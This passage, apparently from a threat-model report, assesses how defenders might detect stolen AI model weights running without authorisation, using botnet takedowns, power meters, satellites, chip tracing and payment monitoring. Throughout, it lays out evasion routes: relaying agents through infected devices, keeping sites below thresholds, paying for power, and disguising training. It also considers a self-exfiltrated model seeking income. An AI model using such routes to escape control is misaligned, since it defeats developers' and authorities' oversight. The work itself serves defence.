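Defenders usually knew about these botnets well before they stopped them. They knew about Sality for 23 years, and Kapko reports that the police work behind its takedown went back to 2017. RSocks lasted five years after the FBI's purchases. Police spent nearly two years mapping Emotet, a botnet with several hundred servers, before they seized it, according to ITPro's *Europol takes down 'dangerous' Emotet botnet*.

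Recent cases have moved faster. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that Kimwolf began to spread in October 2025 and that on 2 January 2026 the security firm Synthient revealed how it was spreading. The disclosure slowed Kimwolf somewhat, and the takedown followed 11 weeks later. The FBI seized NetNut's domains 13 days after security firms published their findings, though investigators had probably started work before publication.

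Part of the delay is legal, because servers may sit in several countries and police need evidence and court orders in each. HUMAN Security's *Inside the Disruption of BADBOX 2.0* (2025) notes that the operators live in countries without extradition treaties, so the company concentrated on cutting off their income. It blocked their fraudulent advertising traffic, then blocked them again when they changed tactics, until they gave up that part of the business.

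The number of devices makes a complete clean-up difficult. Sinkholes took control of nearly 500,000 BADBOX 2.0 devices, almost half of HUMAN's estimate at the time. Even a sinkholed device stays infected until its owner removes the malware or throws the device away. The FBI and its partners went further with Qakbot, a botnet of more than 700,000 computers, by remotely deleting the malware from victims' machines (U.S. Department of Justice, *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*).

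#### Why botnets come back

Seizing servers does not remove the people who know how to build a botnet. 911 S5 shut down in July 2022, and Spur's *CloudRouter* later identified a new proxy service as its likely successor. The U.S. Justice Department confirmed the connection when it seized the new service along with the old one's servers. The department also says that Qakbot's alleged leader found other ways to supply malware to criminal gangs after Qakbot's 2023 takedown.

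Proxy companies can recover from a disruption without infecting new devices. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Google’s Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks* (2026) reports that operators who lose their devices buy capacity from competitors and resell it. IPIDEA, NetNut's biggest rival, did this after Google disrupted its network in January 2026.

The effect of the March 2026 takedown is hard to measure. Cloudflare counted 805 attacks above one terabit per second in the second quarter and 251 in the third. Cloudflare thinks the takedown may explain the fall, but the fall came one quarter later than expected. Botnets descended from Mirai, an old and widely copied DDoS program, still produced 46.5% of the attack traffic Cloudflare blocked in the third quarter.

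Discovery would probably harm someone with a stolen model more than it harmed Sality's operator. The thief could buy access to another relay network after losing one, but a developer who learned that its weights had leaked could ask cloud providers and the police to look for that model. Finding one infected device would therefore help defenders even if they could not clean the rest.

### How much of a botnet could run a large model?

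Most infected devices could not hold any part of a frontier model. Most of those in the Aisuru group were video recorders, cameras and routers, and most of the BADBOX and NetNut devices were cheap TV boxes or similar products. None of these has a useful accelerator or close to the 16.8 GB that an average layer of Kimi K3 needs, so even a botnet of three million of them could not run K3.

Botnets of ordinary computers are a better prospect, but only the few machines with a powerful graphics card would be useful. Police and security companies rarely report which cards infected computers have, so any estimate of the share with a powerful one is a guess. Cards with 24 GB of memory are expensive and sell mainly to gamers and people who work with graphics or AI, so surveys of gaming computers would overstate the share. A range of one in 1,000 to one in 100 seems reasonable for infected home and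 office computers, though the upper end is probably generous.

The table shows how many copies of K3 such machines could hold, with one layer on each of 93 machines.

| Botnet of computers | Infected machines | Copies if 1 in 1,000 has a 24 GB card | Copies if 1 in 100 has one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sality at the takedown | 15,000 | 0 | 1 |
| 911 S5, computers for rent in 2022 | 120,000 | 1 | 12 |
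| Qakbot | 700,000 | 7 | 75 |

These are upper limits, because they assume that every machine is switched on. If home computers are on for a third of the day, a botnet of Qakbot's size could keep about 25 copies running at the top of the range and two at the bottom. Slow home connections would also limit each copy to roughly a fifth of the work of a server with eight B300s. The 700,000 infected computers would therefore do the work of about five such servers at best, and less than half of one at worst.

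The owners of these machines are also more likely than most to notice, because they bought a powerful card for demanding work and a layer of K3 would take up most of its memory.

The malware would also be much larger than usual. Zorz reports that one of the repositories that supplied BADBOX 3.0's components handled 367,023 requests in a month and sent out 482.7 GB, or about 1.3 megabytes per request. The same amount of data would deliver only 28 layers of K3, less than a third of one copy.

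A captured computer would give researchers unusually good evidence. Its disk or graphics memory would contain part of the weights, which the developer could compare with its own files. Its software would also store the addresses of the machines holding neighbouring layers.

A botnet of computers would therefore be a poor home for stolen frontier weights, though its machines could still run small, freely available models.

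### Relays and income

A botnet would be more useful to a model that runs elsewhere. The model could stay on a few rented or hijacked servers while its agents reached the internet through infected home devices. Relaying traffic needs no accelerator, so every infected TV box and router could take part. If a model on eight B300s exchanged 12 GB of text a day with its agents, and that traffic were split evenly across 200,000 devices, each device would carry only about 60 kilobytes a day.

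This would weaken one of the better signs of an unauthorised deployment. When an agent scans networks or tries many passwords, the victim can normally trace the activity to the server that sent it. With a relay, the victim would trace it to a stranger's home instead. The owner of the accelerators could still see missing chips, and a cloud provider could still see what a customer rents.

Defenders can recognise many relays. For one of the apps that BADBOX 3.0 impersonated, HUMAN identified 80% of the US advertising requests as coming from residential proxies. Websites can refuse these connections or ask for further proof of identity, though they will turn away some innocent owners of infected devices.

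Sharing a relay network also has risks for the operator. In one week of June 2026, Google saw 316 groups of attackers, including spies and ordinary criminals, using suspected NetNut relays. Any of them could attract an investigation unrelated to AI. When police seize the servers behind such a network, they may find records of its customers.

Income is the other use. According to the indictment, 911 S5's alleged operator, YunHe Wang, received about $99 million from proxy sales between 2018 and July 2022, or roughly $1.8 million a month. At $5 per chip-hour, that would rent about 490 accelerators around the clock. Few botnets earn anything like this much:

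- SocksEscort, a proxy network of routers and other devices, took about $5.8 million from customers, CyberScoop reports. Spread over six years, that would rent about 22 accelerators.
- CrowdStrike estimates that Sality's operator stole at least $150,000 of cryptocurrency over eight years with the botnet's main program. That is less than half the rent of one accelerator, although the coins later rose in value and other programs brought in more.

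A rough comparison shows why an operator would prefer using bots as relays to running the model on them. If 911 S5 earned its average income from the 120,000 computers that the Sherbrooke researchers counted, each brought in about $15 a month. The income from about 2,000 ordinary computers would then cover the $29,000 monthly rent of a server with eight B300s. Matching that server's output by running K3 on infected computers would take about 146,000 of them, even if one in 100 had a suitable graphics card.

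The income estimate is the weaker part of this comparison, because the number of computers for rent changed over time and another service might charge less. But income per relay would have to be about 70 times lower for the two options to be equal. A network of 2,000 relays would also be far smaller than any botnet in the table of cases, so investigators might take longer to notice it or give it a low priority.

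## What could grid operators and satellites detect?

A server with eight B300s draws up to about 17 kilowatts (kW), which a utility has to supply unless the operator generates electricity on site. The utility knows the address, the account holder and how much power it delivers. Larger sites also need cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. Whether anyone could pick out an unauthorised deployment this way depends mainly on its size.

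Both methods help only when the deployment's operator houses the accelerators itself. A cloud provider's electricity meter covers the whole building, so one customer's eight B300s would be less than 0.2% of the load at a 10-megawatt (MW) data centre. A hijacked server already has a power supply, and its consumption barely changes if its chips were already busy.

### What a utility knows

A utility learns of a large site before it opens, because the developer has to request a connection and the utility may need to build new equipment. Outsiders see much less. Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects, explains in *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* that the United States has no public queue of data-centre connection requests. Developers often work through holding companies with uninformative names, such as Meta's Wildcat LLC. A government that obtained the utility's records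 might still have to find out who owned the holding company.

A small site may not need a new grid connection. A modern US house often has a 200-amp supply, which can carry 48 kW at 240 volts. Eight B300s need about a third of that. A rack of 72 GB300s needs about 153 kW, which is too much for a house but within the existing supply of many commercial buildings.

Once a site is running, the utility can look at the shape of its load over the day. A common measure is the load factor:

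load factor = average load ÷ peak load

A shop that draws 100 kW for ten hours and 20 kW for the other fourteen averages 53 kW, so its load factor is 0.53. Accelerators that run day and night might stay between 90 and 100 kW, for a load factor of about 0.95. A stolen model whose agents ran continuously would have a similarly steady load. One that served customers in a single time zone would have a more ordinary daily pattern.

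Cryptocurrency mines, telephone exchanges, cold stores, smelters, chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants also run around the clock, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). Koopmanschap and Barten work at the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, and their paper examines how well governments could enforce an international agreement on AI, including how small a computing site would have to be to escape detection.

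### Three sizes of site

Koopmanschap and Barten measure sites in H100-equivalents and assume that each H100-equivalent draws about 1 kW, including overheads. The table also shows how many GB300s the same power could run, at about 2 kW each.

| Load | H100-equivalents | GB300s | Cooling equipment outside | Who else has a similar load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 10,000 | 5,000 | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | Large data centres, mines, heavy industry, big hospital and university campuses |
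| 1 MW | 1,000 | 500 | Air-cooled chillers on the roof or a concrete pad | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, cold stores |
| 100 kW | 100 | 50 | A few ordinary condensers | Millions of medium-sized businesses |

A 10 MW site has unusually large cooling equipment for the size of its building. It needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor space, and few buildings of that size have a cooling tower. In the United States, 3% of commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 43% of larger buildings. Data centre cooling towers also tend to stand on the ground in tall rows, whereas other commercial buildings usually have small units on the roof.

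Cooling towers are economical only above 5 to 10 MW. A 1 MW site would normally use air-cooled chillers, which look like long boxes with fans on top. Nearly a fifth of US commercial floor space is in buildings with central chillers, so a chiller beside a medium-sized building is unremarkable. A 100 kW site fits in a 12-metre container and releases its heat through a packaged air-conditioning unit, the same type found in 43% of US commercial buildings.

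The power readings become ambiguous in much the same way. An earlier study that Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimated that the world has 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 100 kW. Those above 10 MW are few enough to check one by one, although the true number is probably higher because the study missed many corporate and Chinese sites. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with an average capacity of 75 MW, and investigators could check those too, but they could not check every business that uses 100 kW day and night.

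Koopmanschap and Barten suggest combining satellite images with power records, since a building that looks normal may still draw an unusual amount of electricity. They call the two sources independent. The data do reach an investigator separately, but both sources can raise some of the same false alarms. A hospital, for example, has both a steady load and a chiller plant, so it would come up in both searches.

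### How small a site can satellites find?

The 10 MW threshold is based largely on one open-source project by the researcher Joshua Clymer, who built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the program found every data centre in its test sample above 10 MW. It missed all four below that size (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW), one of which was a small university cluster.

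Four sites are too few to establish a detection rate. A program that found half of all small data centres would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. The sample also has no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the real threshold could be anywhere in that range. The cooling-equipment explanation makes a threshold near 5 to 10 MW plausible, and I would give it more weight than the four misses. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

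#### How analysts find large sites

Epoch AI's project to map large AI data centres shows what a skilled team can do with public information. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes three features that together distinguish a data centre from a warehouse or factory:

- cooling units with rows of fans, on the roof or around the building
- backup generators, usually rectangular boxes lined up along a wall
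- a substation, where high-voltage power lines arrive

By counting the cooling units and measuring their fans, analysts can also estimate how much power the computers use:

computing power load = capacity of each cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, the formula's estimate was between 77% and 118% of that figure. The estimate can be badly wrong if analysts misidentify the equipment. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got an impossible 1.5 gigawatts for one building.

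Epoch AI mostly finds its sites through company announcements, news stories, permits and social media, then uses images to confirm the details. An unauthorised operator would not announce anything. Even with announcements and other leads, Epoch AI estimated on 3 December 2026 that its map covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity (90% range 30% to 79%). It warns that its map may miss many sites below 100 MW, ten times the threshold that Koopmanschap and Barten use. The two figures are compatible because a program may recognise a 10 MW site once somebody gives it the right location.

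Searching by satellite without a lead would be expensive. The Federation of American Scientists, a US research organisation, reports in *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* that commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. Imaging all of Malaysia once, about 330,000 square kilometres, would cost about $5 million at the lowest price and about $100 million at $300 per square kilometre. Individual cooling fans show up clearly only in the sharpest images, which have pixels of 30 centimetres or less.

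FAS limits its study to sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, because smaller ones may occupy existing buildings with no clear outward sign. Some large sites are also hard to recognise. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, though each can hold tens of thousands of accelerators.

#### Heat

Thermal cameras can show whether a site is operating. In January 2026 the British company SatVu released a 3.5-metre resolution image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. Lagonsin (2026), in *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas*, reports that the image showed heat from the cooling systems, transformers and electrical yards. SatVu sells this service to investors who want to know when a new data centre starts operating. The mine is one of the largest in the country, so the image is weak evidence of how a small site would look.

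Scher and Thiergart suggest looking for buildings that stay within a narrow temperature range all day, because the chips run continuously. This would distinguish a data centre from an office, but not from a cold store or a factory with a night shift. They also doubt that satellites could tell an AI data centre from any other kind. No published method uses images to identify which model a building's computers are running.

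### What fits below 10 MW

A 10 MW site can power 5,000 accelerators at 2 kW each, enough for 625 copies of a model that needs eight. If the chips were GB300s running Kimi K3 at the speed assumed in the cost estimates, they could support about 12,000 coding agents at once.

The true number of chips may be lower. Epoch AI's method multiplies a chip's rated power by about 1.74 to include the rest of the server and network, then by 1.2 to 1.4 for cooling and other losses. For a 1.4 kW chip this gives 2.9 to 3.4 kW, so 10 MW would support about 2,900 to 3,400 accelerators, or 370 to 430 copies of the model at eight chips each. These factors describe the peak capacity a site needs, and actual consumption is usually lower.

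Of the four deployments in the cost estimates, only the one with 10,000 accelerators exceeds the threshold, at about 21 MW, and only if its operator keeps all the hardware at one site. Separate copies of a model don't need to communicate, so three sites of 7 MW each could do the same work, each below the threshold. The threshold is therefore much less useful for detecting the running of a finished model than for detecting training.

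More efficient chips will let more computing fit below the same limit. Google's data centre in Omaha has about 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW of computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*. Epoch AI projects 904,000 on 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028, which would raise H100-equivalents per megawatt about 2.7 times, from 840 to 2,290. Part of the increase comes from adding modern chips to a site that still has old ones, so someone who bought only the newest chips today would already exceed Omaha's current average.

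Smaller models have the same effect. K2-Horizon's weights fit on one 288 GB accelerator, so 5,000 accelerators could run about 5,000 copies. If a site's danger depends on what its models can do, a threshold set in megawatts will need to fall over time, and satellites and power meters will become less useful as it falls.

### Counting chips

Investigators could also trace who bought the accelerators. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips and memory, so their sales records cover nearly all of the supply.

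Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. These figures are probably in H100-equivalents, a measure of computing power, since 20.2 million is close to Epoch AI's estimate of the total sold by the end of 2025. Chinese companies own about 1.1 million of the remaining 4.5 million. The other 3.4 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners.

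Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these too, leaving roughly a million H100-equivalents with no known owner. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. A machine with eight B300s equals about 20 H100s, so a million H100-equivalents would amount to about 50,000 such machines, far more than any deployment considered here needs.

Epoch AI "traced" chips by estimating who owns them, not by following each one from the factory to a building. Its *Methodology* for these estimates explains that Epoch AI starts with sales figures from Nvidia and other vendors, then divides them among customers using company statements, analysts' estimates and each company's spending. The results are reasonable for large companies but too coarse to show that any chips are missing. For example, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* gives a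 range of 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents for Google's own chips, a spread equal to 70,000 machines with eight B300s each.

The estimates also leave out chips smuggled into China and cover only ownership. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out that most leading AI developers rent their chips. An intruder on a university's cluster, or an unauthorised customer of a cloud company, would be using chips that the count correctly assigns to a legitimate owner.

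Suppliers of other equipment might fill some of the gaps. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests asking the companies that sell specialised data-centre components where their products went, and combining their answers with inspections and public information, such as news reports and social media posts about construction. This could expose a site with thousands of accelerators, because its builders need unusual quantities of cooling plant, transformers and network equipment. A single server in an ordinary room requires few purchases that a specialist supplier would remember.

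### The test from illegal mining

Illegal cryptocurrency mines provide evidence of how small a computing site the authorities can find, and Malaysia has the best public record of them. Its national utility, Tenaga Nasional Berhad (TNB), found 13,827 premises that had stolen electricity for mining between 2020 and August 2025, according to The Block's *Malaysia uncovers $1 billion in power theft losses from illegal crypto mining* (2025). The losses came to at least RM4.57 billion ($1.1 billion), an average of about RM330,000 ($80,000) per site.

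The mines were small. *Malaysia seized 75,000 mining rigs. The grid wars are real* (2026) reports, from figures given to parliament, that police seized 75,578 machines in 3,049 raids between 2022 and May 2026, or about 25 machines per raid. A mining machine typically draws 1.5 to 3.5 kW, depending on its age, so the machines seized in an average raid would have drawn roughly 40 to 90 kW in total. That is less than a rack of GB300s draws, and no more than about a hundredth of the 10 MW at which satellites become useful.

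A Bitcoin mine in one house in the state of Melaka used even less power. Fintech News Malaysia's *TNB Loses RM30 Million to Illegal Bitcoin Mining in Melaka* (2026) puts the electricity theft there at RM8,000 a month. At RM0.50 per kilowatt-hour, this would be a steady load of about 22 kW, slightly more than eight B300s would draw. The mine also disrupted power to three nearby homes.

#### How the mines are found

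The most useful tool is probably a meter on the local transformer, the equipment that supplies a street or group of buildings. TNB has installed these in a pilot project, according to The Vibes' *TNB reports RM4.57 billion loss from illegal electricity use in cryptocurrency mining*. The calculation is simple:

unexplained power = power leaving the transformer − power recorded by customers' meters

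Some electricity always turns into heat in the cables, but 50 kW of continuous theft would be hard to explain that way. The utility can tell from the gap which group of buildings to search. TNB also uses smart meters to monitor consumption in real time and keeps a database of owners and tenants it suspects of theft.

Police then look for the building. The Star's *Bitcoin miners hunted after stealing US$1bil of electricity from Malaysian grid* (2025) describes drones with heat sensors flying over shops and empty houses while officers on the ground carry handheld devices that detect irregular power use. Police find some mines because neighbours complain about noise. In a few cases, neighbours reported strange birdsong, which turned out to be a recording meant to cover the machines' noise.

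Illegal crypto mining is a problem in other countries too. Malaysiakini's *How crypto miners are stealing power in Southeast Asia* (2026) links it to organised crime and strain on national grids. In May 2026, Thailand's Department of Special Investigation arrested a suspect in a mining network on a warrant issued more than five months earlier (DSI, 2026).

#### How long the mines lasted

Reports rarely give a mine's start date, but the losses allow a rough estimate of how long it ran. If each machine draws 3 kW and electricity costs RM0.50 per kilowatt-hour, a machine uses about RM1,100 of electricity a month. Dividing the loss by this amount and by the number of machines gives the number of months the mine ran.

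| Case | Sites | Machines | Loss | Time running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kajang, October 2022 | 5 | 349 | Over RM1.3 million | About 3.5 months |
| Perak, July 2026 | 2 | 62 | RM60,000 | Just under a month |
| Johor, July 2026 | 4 | 71 | Not reported | About a month, according to police |
| Melaka, all cases in 2025 | 85 | Assumed 25 per site | RM29.6 million | About a year |
| All of Malaysia, 2020 to August 2025 | 13,827 | Assumed 25 per site | RM4.57 billion | About a year |

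The Kajang figures come from the Energy Commission's *ST Seizes Bitcoin Machines Worth Over RM2 Million* (2022), the Perak figures from The Star's *Perak Tengah cops seize 62 crypto mining rigs over RM60,000 electricity theft* (2026), and the Johor figures from The Straits Times' *3 arrested in Johor for stealing electricity to mine cryptocurrency* (2026). Bernama's *Bitcoin Mining* (2026) gives the totals for Melaka.

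The estimates in the last two rows are the weakest, because the number of machines per site is an average from raids over a different period. If the machines were older and drew only 1.5 kW, every estimate would double. Still, a typical mine seems to have stolen electricity for between several months and two years. The individual raids that reached the news may have come sooner than usual.

Melaka's figures also show no sign that detection is speeding up. The state had 30 cases and RM10.46 million in losses in 2024, and 85 cases and RM29.63 million in losses in 2025. The loss per case was about RM349,000 in both years. A state official took the rise in cases to mean that more people were mining illegally, but it could also mean that TNB was finding more of them.

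### Electricity that somebody pays for

Malaysian authorities regularly find sites no larger than a small deployment of a stolen model, but most of their methods depend on the operator stealing electricity. If the operator pays for the electricity, the meter records it and the transformer shows no unexplained gap. The police then usually have no crime to investigate, and the utility has no loss to recover and a commercial reason to keep a large customer who pays on time.

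Miners have a strong reason to steal electricity, because it is their main running cost. Someone running a stolen model would save little by stealing it, because electricity costs less than a tenth as much as owning the chips, and doing so would expose them to every method TNB uses to detect theft.

Some signs remain even when the electricity bill is paid. The machines still give off heat and noise, which a drone operator or a neighbour might notice, though they would have little reason to suspect anything other than an air conditioner. A utility could also look for customers whose consumption doesn't match the building. Drawing 17 kW day and night is odd for an empty house but normal for a restaurant or small factory.

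The electricity account may not be in the name of the person using the power. Yahya (2026) reports in *Pemilik rumah sewa jadi mangsa pelombongan Bitcoin berdepan tuntutan TNB* that the landlord of a rented house faces claims from TNB for hundreds of thousands of ringgit after the house was used to mine bitcoin. *Bitcoin Mining Power Theft Costs Nation RM700 Mln A Year* (Bernama, 2026) reports that Malaysia's deputy energy minister has advised landlords to put the account in the tenant's name. This protects landlords and gives the utility a better record of who is using the power.

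As with cloud monitoring, a general search is difficult because unauthorised deployments are rare and many ordinary businesses have steady loads. After a reported theft, the utility could look for steady loads that began in the following weeks, but it would still need information from chip sellers or cloud companies to narrow the list.

### The rhythm of training

A power meter can reveal more about what a site is doing if it takes readings quickly enough. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a way to recognise training from the power supply of a whole building. This method supports agreements under which an inspector monitors a known data centre without having to trust its operator.

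In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then exchange their results. Power draw rises during the calculation and falls during the exchange, and the cycle repeats about once a second. The frequency drifts because every chip has to wait for the slowest one, which may be overheating or have a congested network link. A test for one fixed frequency therefore soon loses the signal.

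The researchers therefore used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy. It cuts a five-minute recording into overlapping 16-second pieces and calculates how strong each frequency is in each piece. It then searches for the strongest path through the pieces, penalising sudden jumps in frequency. Unlike random variation, a drifting training signal produces a continuous strong path.

In simulations, this method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1% of recordings from sites without a main training run. The detection rate of a conventional test for a fixed frequency fell from 98% to 23% as the drift increased. The most effective of eight disguises tested hid the training in up to 73% of five-minute recordings, but a full day of monitoring still caught at least 87% of the runs. In small experiments, that disguise nearly doubled the computation needed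 to train a model to the same standard.

These results do not apply to a stolen model that is only answering requests. A server doing inference adds and removes requests at every step, so its power draw varies without a steady rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues used inference as the normal activity that should not trigger an alarm.

A few kinds of inference might trigger it by accident. Processing a large batch of documents can produce a regular cycle, and so can a group of servers that only read prompts. The researchers treat these as false alarms to avoid.

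Detection also requires a meter that takes at least two readings a second, with each reading averaged over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. Utilities' smart meters commonly record consumption only every 15 to 60 minutes, so an inspector would have to install special equipment, and to do that they would already need to know where the site is.

The method would be most useful against an operator who wanted to compete with a leading laboratory, since that requires training as well as inference. So far the evidence comes entirely from simulations. Published measurements support the model of training power, but the researchers designed the model of inference power themselves and have not compared it with recordings from a real data centre.

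### Private power and undersea sites

An operator can avoid the utility by generating electricity on site. At large sites, gas turbines have tall exhaust stacks that satellites can see. They also need an air-quality permit in the United States, and Epoch AI finds these permits especially informative. Koopmanschap and Barten consider on-site generation a fairly easy way to avoid the utility at any scale, which therefore seems too pessimistic for large sites. A small generator is much less conspicuous, though it costs more to run than a grid connection and neighbours may notice the noise and fuel deliveries.

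*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines the more exotic possibility of a state hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. Such a site would release up to 200 MW of heat, but at a depth of 35 metres even a modest current would spread it so widely that the surface would warm by less than its temperature naturally varies. Underwater microphones might pick up the transformers from 5 to 20 kilometres away, although ships and wind farms make similar sounds.

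The site would be most visible during construction. Only about 60 ships in the world can lay submarine cables, and fewer can lay heavy power cables, so analysts could track the ships. Repairs would also attract attention, because many common faults need a technician to unplug or clean something. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, unexpected failures interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days.

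Running a finished model on a few chips avoids most of that trouble. At the failure rate Meta recorded, a machine with eight accelerators would stop unexpectedly about once every nine months. But an operator with so little hardware has no need to put it on the seabed. Teague and colleagues conclude that even a large site would be easier to set up in an ordinary industrial building, where equipment can arrive in normal deliveries and staff can come and go without raising suspicion.

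## What could payment systems and identity checks catch?

Operators who pay for their chips and electricity avoid the methods that catch power thieves, but they still have to get the money and find someone who will sell them computing. Renting eight accelerators at $5 an hour each costs about $29,000 a month. Different companies monitor these two steps, and few see both.

| Step | Who watches | What they see | What they can do |
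|---|---|---|---|
| Getting money | Banks | The account holder's identity; the source and size of transfers | Refuse a payment, close the account, tell the authorities |
| Getting money | Cryptocurrency exchanges | The customer's identity; where the coins came from | Freeze the account |
| Getting money | Stablecoin issuers | Every wallet that holds their tokens, usually without a name | Freeze the tokens in a wallet |
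| Spending it | Card networks and card issuers | The seller, the amount and the card's history | Decline or reverse a payment |
| Spending it | Cloud billing teams | The means of payment, the spending and the chips rented | Ask questions, cap spending, suspend the account |
| Spending it | Hardware sellers | The buyer, the order and the delivery address | Refuse the sale, ask who will use the chips |

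A stablecoin is a token whose issuer promises to keep it at a fixed value, usually one US dollar. Bitcoin and ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, have no issuer.

These checks matter least for governments and large companies, which could pay for a stolen model's accelerators from their normal budgets without their banks seeing anything odd. A criminal group has to make its income look lawful. A model that had copied itself out would have no legal identity, so it would depend on cryptocurrency, somebody else's identity or a person willing to act for it. Anyone it involved might report it.

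### Bills and reporting thresholds

Banks in the United States must report cash transactions above $10,000. Hardly anyone pays a cloud company in cash, and card payments and domestic transfers don't trigger an automatic report at any size. A bank must report a payment of $5,000 or more if it suspects a crime, but something other than the amount has to raise the suspicion.

Some countries collect more. Canadian banks report international electronic transfers of C$10,000 or more, and Australian banks report those of any size. Under the international standard for cryptocurrency, exchanges should pass on the names of the sender and recipient for transfers above $1,000.

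The table compares the rental bills with the $10,000 figure. The last column is a generalisation, because sellers' practices vary.

| Accelerators | Monthly bill at $5 per chip-hour | Time to spend $10,000 | Usual way of paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | $29,000 | 10 days | Card or prepaid credit |
| 72 | $263,000 | 28 hours | Invoice, often after a credit check |
| 1,000 | $3.7 million | 2 hours | Negotiated contract, often with a deposit |
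| 10,000 | $37 million | 12 minutes | Long-term contract, often with outside finance |

The smaller amounts would not stand out, even though every row exceeds $10,000 within a month. Many small software companies spend $29,000 a month on computing, and a bank sees only a customer paying a cloud company. If a bank did report the payment, somebody would still have to notice it among the suspicious activity reports sent to the US Treasury's financial crime office. The office received about 4.6 million of these in its 2023 financial year, or more than 12,000 a day.

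At 1,000 accelerators, the seller's commercial interests prompt more scrutiny of the customer than the law does. A company about to commit $3.7 million worth of scarce chips each month wants to know whether the customer can pay, so it looks at accounts, directors and lenders. Sellers can still misjudge a customer, as two large providers did when the cryptojacker Charles O. Parks III persuaded them to defer his bills.

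### The Binance theft

Cryptocurrency is easier to trace than people often assume. A blockchain is a public ledger of every transfer between addresses, though it doesn't name their owners. Companies such as TRM Labs, Elliptic and Chainalysis follow stolen coins from one address to the next and warn exchanges that might receive them.

The theft from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, is a good test of what this can achieve because the response was unusually fast. TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance*, dated 29 October 2026, the day of the theft, attributes it to a North Korean hacking group called TraderTraitor. Radcliffe's *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* reports that the FBI blamed North Korea two days later and published a list of addresses for the industry to block.

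Most of the money left Binance in about 20 minutes. Tether, which issues the stablecoin USDT, froze 971 million of the stolen tokens 37 minutes after the main transfers, and Circle froze 823 million of its USDC three minutes later. Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026) points out that nobody could freeze the stolen bitcoin and ether.

The next table shows what had happened to the money by late November. The percentages are shares of TRM Labs' total of $6.36 billion.

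| Date | What happened | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 October | Tether and Circle froze tokens within 40 minutes | $1.8 billion | 28% |
| 30 October | Total frozen so far | Nearly $2.7 billion | 42% |
| 12 November | US courts had authorised seizure or restraint | Over $1.2 billion | 19% |
| 20 November | Total frozen or seized | $2.85 billion | 45% |
| 20 November | Still in addresses linked to the theft | $2.35 billion | 37% |
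| By 22 November | An independent investigator's estimate of recoveries | $32 million | 0.5% |

The 30 October total comes from TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto*. The 12 November figures come from Greig's *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft* (2026), and the $1.2 billion seized is part of the money already frozen. The later figures come from Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026), and those for 20 November are Elliptic's. Elliptic values the whole theft slightly higher, at $6.43 billion. About $1.2 billion of that is in neither of Elliptic's two groups, though changes in coin prices could explain part of the difference.

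Binance may not have recovered even the $32 million. The security council of Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, moved those coins to a protected wallet, where they stay until the network's members vote to release them. Binance had not publicly confirmed getting anything back. It replaced its customers' coins by 13 November using its own reserves and insurance fund.

A company can freeze some tokens within minutes, but returning them requires a court case. The US government normally files a forfeiture claim, and a judge then decides who has a legitimate right to the money, as AP's *FBI says US has seized $1.2 billion worth of cryptocurrency* (2026) explains. On 18 November, Binance obtained a worldwide freezing order from a court in Abu Dhabi for up to $6.5 billion, much of it in coins that no company can freeze.

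#### Why quick attribution recovered so little

The thieves, or launderers working for them, moved the coins faster than people could check them. By 2 November they had used about 12,000 wallets and were switching to a new one every 25 seconds, according to Elliptic's figures in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026). By 20 November they had used more than 27,000 wallets on at least 16 blockchains. A seller who checks a wallet once may find it clean, then receive stolen money from it a few hours later.

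Several trading platforms also said they were decentralised and couldn't stop anyone's transactions. Knowing who took the money doesn't help much if the coins have no issuer and the platform has no operator willing or able to act.

Three weeks after the theft, however, Elliptic found few signs that the attackers had turned the coins into money they could spend. This is the best evidence here that spending stolen cryptocurrency is harder than stealing it. But Michael Barnhart, who studies North Korean hackers at the security company DTEX, told Greig that TraderTraitor usually passes its coins to Chinese launderers at once, for a lump sum or a percentage. If so, the hackers may already have been paid, and the launderers bear the risk that the coins will be frozen.

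#### Smaller thefts

Freezing 45% of the stolen money does little to prevent a small deployment. Renting eight accelerators for a month would require stealing about $53,000 instead of $29,000. The freeze would probably also catch a smaller share, because the US Secret Service and the stablecoin issuers don't coordinate within minutes over a theft of $53,000.

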